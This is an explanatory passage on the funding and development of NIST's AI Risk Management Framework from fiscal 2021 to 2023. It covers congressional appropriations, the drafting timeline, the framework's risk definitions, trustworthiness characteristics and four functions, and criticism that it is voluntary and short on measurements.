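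The final law gave STRS $850 million, $62 million more than in fiscal 2021. The increase was about half what the Senate had wanted, and the total was $65.6 million less than the President had requested.

| | Fiscal 2021 law | Senate draft, fiscal 2022 | Fiscal 2022 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRS | $788 million | $913.1 million | $850 million |
| Quantum science | At least $46.5 million | Up to $61.8 million | At least $49 million |

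The opening paragraph on STRS in *Division B--Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2022*, Congress's joint statement for that year, keeps funding for advanced communications, semiconductors, greenhouse-gas measurement and disaster research grants at or above fiscal 2021 levels. It also sets minimums for quantum science and for a programme that promotes good management. It gives no amount for AI and does not mention the framework, so it does not show how much of the Senate's $15 million Congress kept, or whether it kept the Senate's order for a progress report.

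The Senate had proposed the same $15 million increase for quantum science as for AI, but the final minimum for quantum science was only about $2.5 million above the fiscal 2021 minimum. That small increase, together with STRS growth of half what was expected, suggests that a full $15 million increase for AI would have been hard to fit in, though negotiators could still have favoured AI over other programmes.

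The Senate's most important order was to continue the framework, which section 5301 already required NIST to finish whatever the negotiators decided. NIST would owe a progress report only if the negotiators kept that order, and by then the report would have done little to speed up the work. President Biden signed the appropriations law on 15 March 2022, almost halfway through the fiscal year. A report due 180 days later would have reached the committees in September, less than four months before the framework's legal deadline.

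## Fiscal year 2023: the framework is finished

NIST released the AI RMF on 26 January 2023, four weeks after President Biden signed the spending law for fiscal 2023. By then it had done nearly all the work with money from fiscal 2021 and 2022 and stopgap funding from the autumn of 2022. The fiscal 2023 bills therefore had little effect on whether NIST finished the framework. They mattered more for later research on measuring the risks it describes.

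### Eighteen months of drafting

The public part of the work began on 29 July 2021, when NIST (2021) asked how organisations that build and use AI might deal with its risks, and how to develop a framework for managing them. Answers were due on 19 August. NIST extended the deadline to 15 September, but published the notice on 24 August, five days after the original deadline.

Stanford's *Response to "Request for Information"* supported the project and called it "a monumental undertaking". NIST's earlier guides had mostly dealt with one kind of digital risk, such as cybersecurity. AI can be a component of almost any digital product, so Congress had in effect asked for a guide to digital risk in general. Other respondents worried about who would take part. In *Comment Template for Responses to NIST Artifical Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, Englander and Wang (2021) urged NIST to seek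 out AI safety researchers, who study how to keep AI systems from causing unintended harm.

The later steps appear in NIST's *AI RMF Development* (2021), a timeline the agency kept updating, and in the law firm Wiley's *NIST Seeks Feedback on Draft AI Risk Management Framework* (2022).

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 29 July 2021 | Request for information |
| 19–21 October 2021 | First workshop |
| 13 December 2021 | Concept paper |
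| 17 March 2022 | First draft, with comments due 29 April |
| 29–31 March 2022 | Second workshop |
| 18 August 2022 | Second draft, with comments due 29 September |
| 18–19 October 2022 | Third workshop |
| 26 January 2023 | Version 1.0 |

According to FedScoop's *NIST releases expanded artificial intelligence risk management framework draft*, NIST's second draft simplified the discussion of risk, added a section on who should use the framework, and explained how the risks of AI differ from those of ordinary software. NIST received about 400 sets of formal comments on the drafts alone, from more than 240 organisations. Just over 40 organisations had responded when it drafted the AI standards plan in 2019.

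NIST narrowly missed both of Congress's deadlines. The appropriators ordered it to set up a process within 180 days, by 25 June 2021, and NIST issued its request for information 34 days later. It may have organised the work internally before then, which would arguably have satisfied the order. The defense act required the framework itself by 1 January 2023, and NIST missed that deadline by 25 days. Both delays were short compared with the eight months by which NIST missed the House's deadline for a report on AI careers. But there is no sign that the Senate committee's October 2021 request to work "expeditiously" sped up the framework. In August 2022 NIST was already planning to publish it in January 2023.

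### How NIST defines risk and trustworthiness

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. A frequent minor error and a rare disaster can both be serious risks under this definition. NIST gives no formula for weighing one against the other. The definition also covers good consequences, so managing risk includes looking for benefits as well as preventing harm to people, organisations and the environment.

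NIST gives two main reasons for treating AI separately from other software. The data behind a system can change over time, sometimes without warning, and alter how the system performs. Whether a system causes harm also depends on who operates it and what they use it for, not just on its code.

As in its 2019 standards plan, NIST leaves organisations to decide how much risk to accept, within the laws and rules that already apply to them. The framework's firmest advice is that development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" if severe harm is occurring, significant harm is imminent or catastrophic risks are present, until the risk can be managed sufficiently. Each organisation still judges for itself whether those conditions apply.

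The framework describes a trustworthy system through seven characteristics:

| Characteristic | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | The system does what its intended use requires and keeps doing so over time |
| Safe | Under defined conditions, it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment |
| Secure and resilient | It resists attack and unauthorised use, and withstands or recovers from unexpected events |
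| Accountable and transparent | People can get information about the system and its outputs, and someone answers for the results |
| Explainable and interpretable | People can find out how the system reached an output and what the output means |
| Privacy-enhanced | Its design protects anonymity, confidentiality and people's control over their information |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Its developers and users deal with discrimination and other harmful bias |

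NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics of trustworthiness, because a system that does not work cannot be trustworthy in any other way. The characteristics can also conflict. Techniques that protect privacy may make a system less accurate when data are sparse, which can affect decisions about fairness. NIST advises organisations to make such trade-offs openly and justify them, but leaves the choice to each organisation.

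From fiscal 2021 onward, the appropriators had asked for something that sounds narrower, a framework for risks to the "reliability, robustness, and trustworthiness" of AI systems. They listed these as three separate qualities, but NIST made trustworthiness the overall aim and put reliability and robustness (how well a system performs in varied circumstances) under the first of the seven characteristics. The other six could fit under the appropriators' word "trustworthiness", but the breadth of the list comes more from the defense act, and NIST cites the part of that act containing section 5301 as its direction from Congress.

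### The four functions

The second half of the framework sets out what an organisation should do. NIST sorts the work into four functions and divides these into 19 categories and 72 subcategories, each of which describes a result to achieve:

- **Govern:** set policies, assign responsibility and build a culture in which staff take risk seriously.
- **Map:** establish what the system is for, who will use it, whom it could affect and what could go wrong.
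- **Measure:** test the system and track its risks, with numbers where possible and with other evidence where not.
- **Manage:** decide which risks to deal with first, act on them, and keep watching the system in use.

Governing applies throughout the other three functions. NIST expects most users to start mapping once governing is in place, but they can work in a different order, repeat steps or choose only some of the categories.

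Suppose a company is considering software that ranks job applicants. Its executives first take responsibility for the decision, set limits on the errors they will tolerate and name the people who can switch the software off. Staff then map the setting by writing down what the software is supposed to do, what data the vendor used and how a wrong ranking would harm an applicant. They also ask whether the company needs AI for this task.

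If the company goes ahead, it tests the software on applications like those it expects to receive and compares error rates across groups. If the tests show, for example, that the software ranks qualified older applicants too low, the company can have the vendor correct the fault, restrict the software to a minor role beside human reviewers, or drop it. If it keeps the software, it continues to monitor the results and gives applicants a way to appeal.

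The framework does not specify how large a gap between older and younger applicants is too large, or which statistic to use for the comparison. The company has to get those answers from discrimination law, experts or its own judgment.

### Voluntary, and short on measurements

The main criticism of the framework is that nobody has to use it and that it contains few actual measurements. Both points are accurate, and NIST largely concedes them.

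Congress made the framework voluntary in section 5301. NIST also wanted organisations of any size and in any sector to be able to use it, which is hard to combine with detailed requirements. But NIST acknowledges that using the framework will not by itself give an organisation the right incentives, which require commitment from senior leaders. A company whose leaders do not care about the risks can ignore the framework or adopt only the easy parts.

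The government hoped that some of the pressure to follow the framework would come from customers. When NIST began the work, Deputy Commerce Secretary Don Graves suggested that the framework could affect whether new AI products were competitive. That would work only if buyers could tell a trustworthy product from one that merely had the right paperwork, and for that they would need comparable measurements. The lack of such measurements therefore also weakens the voluntary approach.

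NIST explains that lack by saying the science was not ready. There was no consensus on robust, verifiable ways to measure risk and trustworthiness across different uses of AI. Developers can game a metric, or simplify it until it misses what matters. A system may behave differently in a laboratory than in real use, and a company that buys a model may not know how the developer tested it. It is also difficult to compare AI systems' performance with people's, because the systems carry out tasks differently.

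These are good reasons for leaving out numerical limits in 2023, and they fit NIST's 2019 warning against writing standards too early. They are less helpful to a user who needs to act. Measuring is the largest of the framework's four functions, with 22 of the 72 subcategories. One of those 22 calls for users to demonstrate that a system is safe, but NIST does not supply the test, so users must choose their own and record any risks they cannot measure. NIST also had no established way to tell whether the framework makes AI systems more trustworthy, and left that to future work.

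NIST issued companion documents with version 1.0 to help organisations use the framework: a playbook of suggested actions, a roadmap for further research, and "crosswalks" relating the framework to other guidance. It released the first complete playbook on 30 March 2023. NIST also published statements from organisations that had committed to use or promote the framework. These are evidence of early interest, but not of what the organisations later changed.

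### The Senate's last draft before the release

The Senate Appropriations Committee's fiscal 2023 draft came out in July 2022, between NIST's two drafts of the framework. The committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2023* (2022) recommended $974.9 million for STRS, exactly the President's request and $124.9 million more than the account received for fiscal 2022. It also recommended up to $12 million more for AI and the same increase for quantum science.

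The committee also changed its standing instruction to NIST. In fiscal 2020 it had told the agency to develop "resources" for training, testing and comparing AI systems. In fiscal 2023 it told NIST to develop "standards, metrics, and tools" for the same purposes. The new instruction was more precise and better matched what the framework lacked, but it was harder for NIST to carry out alone because private organisations write most American standards. The committee told NIST only to continue its work on the framework. It dropped the previous year's argument about influencing European rules and did not ask for a progress report.

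The House Appropriations Committee (2022) had issued its report a few weeks earlier. The committee proposed an increase of at least $9 million for AI. It reminded NIST of the order to write a framework and wanted an update "as soon as is practicable". It also encouraged NIST to study how to measure bias in algorithms and to give organisations technical guidance on testing for bias before they adopt a system.

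Negotiators published the final agreement in the Congressional Record on 20 December 2022. The programme figures below are increases over fiscal 2022.

| | House report | Senate draft | Final agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRS total | $953 million | $974.9 million | $953 million |
| AI | At least $9 million | Up to $12 million | At least $4 million |
| Quantum science | At least $10 million | Up to $12 million | At least $5 million |
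| Cybersecurity | $18 million | $10 million | At least $7.5 million |

The final minimum of $4 million for AI is less than half the minimum the House had proposed. It is also a third of the Senate's figure, but that comparison is less fair because the Senate had set a maximum. The negotiators made similar cuts to the House's figures for quantum science and cybersecurity, so they do not seem to have singled out AI.

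Local projects were probably one reason for the cuts. Negotiators kept the House's total for STRS but set aside $62.5 million of it for projects at named outside institutions, compared with the House's $18.1 million. That left about $44 million less for everything else in the account. Some of the project money could support AI research. The House's list, for example, included $2 million for a centre for equitable AI and machine learning at Morgan State University in Maryland.

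The negotiators kept somewhat more of the Senate's instructions than of its proposed funding. The House report had no order to develop material for training, testing and comparing AI systems, so the negotiators followed the Senate's language, but they went back to the older word "resources" without explaining why. That word still covers metrics and tools, but it dropped the explicit call for standards. The negotiators combined the Senate's order to continue work on the framework with the House's request for an update, and NIST published the finished document 37 days later. They also adopted the House's language on algorithmic bias, which was more useful by then because it concerned work that NIST still had to do.

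### The CHIPS and Science Act

President Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act on 9 August 2022, between the Senate draft and the final agreement. The act, best known for subsidizing semiconductor manufacturers, also authorized larger budgets for science agencies. It authorized about $979 million for STRS in fiscal 2023, close to the Senate committee's figure and about $26 million more than Congress later provided. It also directed NIST to keep supporting AI research, standards for trustworthy systems and a risk framework, and allowed the agency to set up testbeds.

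The act provided semiconductor money directly. This money does not belong in a count of AI spending, though it can easily be mistaken for an increase in NIST's research budget. The December 2022 agreement assigned $138.6 million of it to STRS for fiscal 2023, on top of the $953 million. Of the $138.6 million, $100 million was for measurement research under the semiconductor programme and the rest was for administration.

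### Was the work underfunded?

The appropriators did not publish enough information to calculate NIST's total spending on AI in these years. In fiscal 2023 the House committee gave totals for NIST's work on cybersecurity, forensic science and emerging-technology standards, but for AI it gave only an increase. The Senate committee and the final negotiators did the same, and none of them stated how many people at NIST worked on AI. The Senate committee directed NIST to produce a detailed spending plan for its highest-priority laboratory programmes, but the negotiators did not repeat that order.

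Congress added $8 million for AI in fiscal 2020, at least $6.5 million in fiscal 2021 and at least $4 million in fiscal 2023. If NIST kept each increase in later budgets, its AI spending in fiscal 2023 was an estimated $18.5 million or more above the fiscal 2019 level. The fiscal 2019 level is unknown, and so is any increase for fiscal 2022.

Section 5301 authorized $77.4 million for fiscal 2023. To reach that total, another $59 million would have had to come from NIST's 2019 base, a fiscal 2022 increase and any spending above the minimums. Since $59 million is about twice the 2019 base of NIST's quantum programme, appropriations probably fell well short of the authorization, as in fiscal 2021.

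NIST's staffing of the project also suggests that the agency was stretched. Elham Tabassi coordinated the framework while also serving as chief of staff of a NIST laboratory, the federal coordinator for AI standards and a member of a national task force on AI research resources. This is weak evidence, since senior officials often hold several posts and Tabassi did not write the framework alone.

However, NIST finished the framework less than a month late. The STRS account as a whole grew by 12 percent in fiscal 2023. The $4 million for AI was a minimum, and the same agreement allowed up to $8 million more for standards in "critical and emerging technologies", some of which could go to AI.

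The two sets of evidence are compatible, because writing a guide costs far less than developing the tests that would let people apply it. A shortage of money would have shown up in the measurement research, where the framework is thinnest. More money might not have closed those gaps by January 2023, because they were partly scientific. But building data sets, testbeds and evaluation methods takes staff and equipment, and for that work $4 million was substantially less than the $9 million or $12 million the two committees had proposed.

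In November 2023 the Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute, which it placed within NIST. Version 1.0 of the AI RMF was still the current edition in August 2026, when NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* said a revision was in progress. According to NIST's *Executive Summary*, the White House had directed NIST in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. That order clearly covers at least one of the framework's 19 categories, which concerns workforce diversity.
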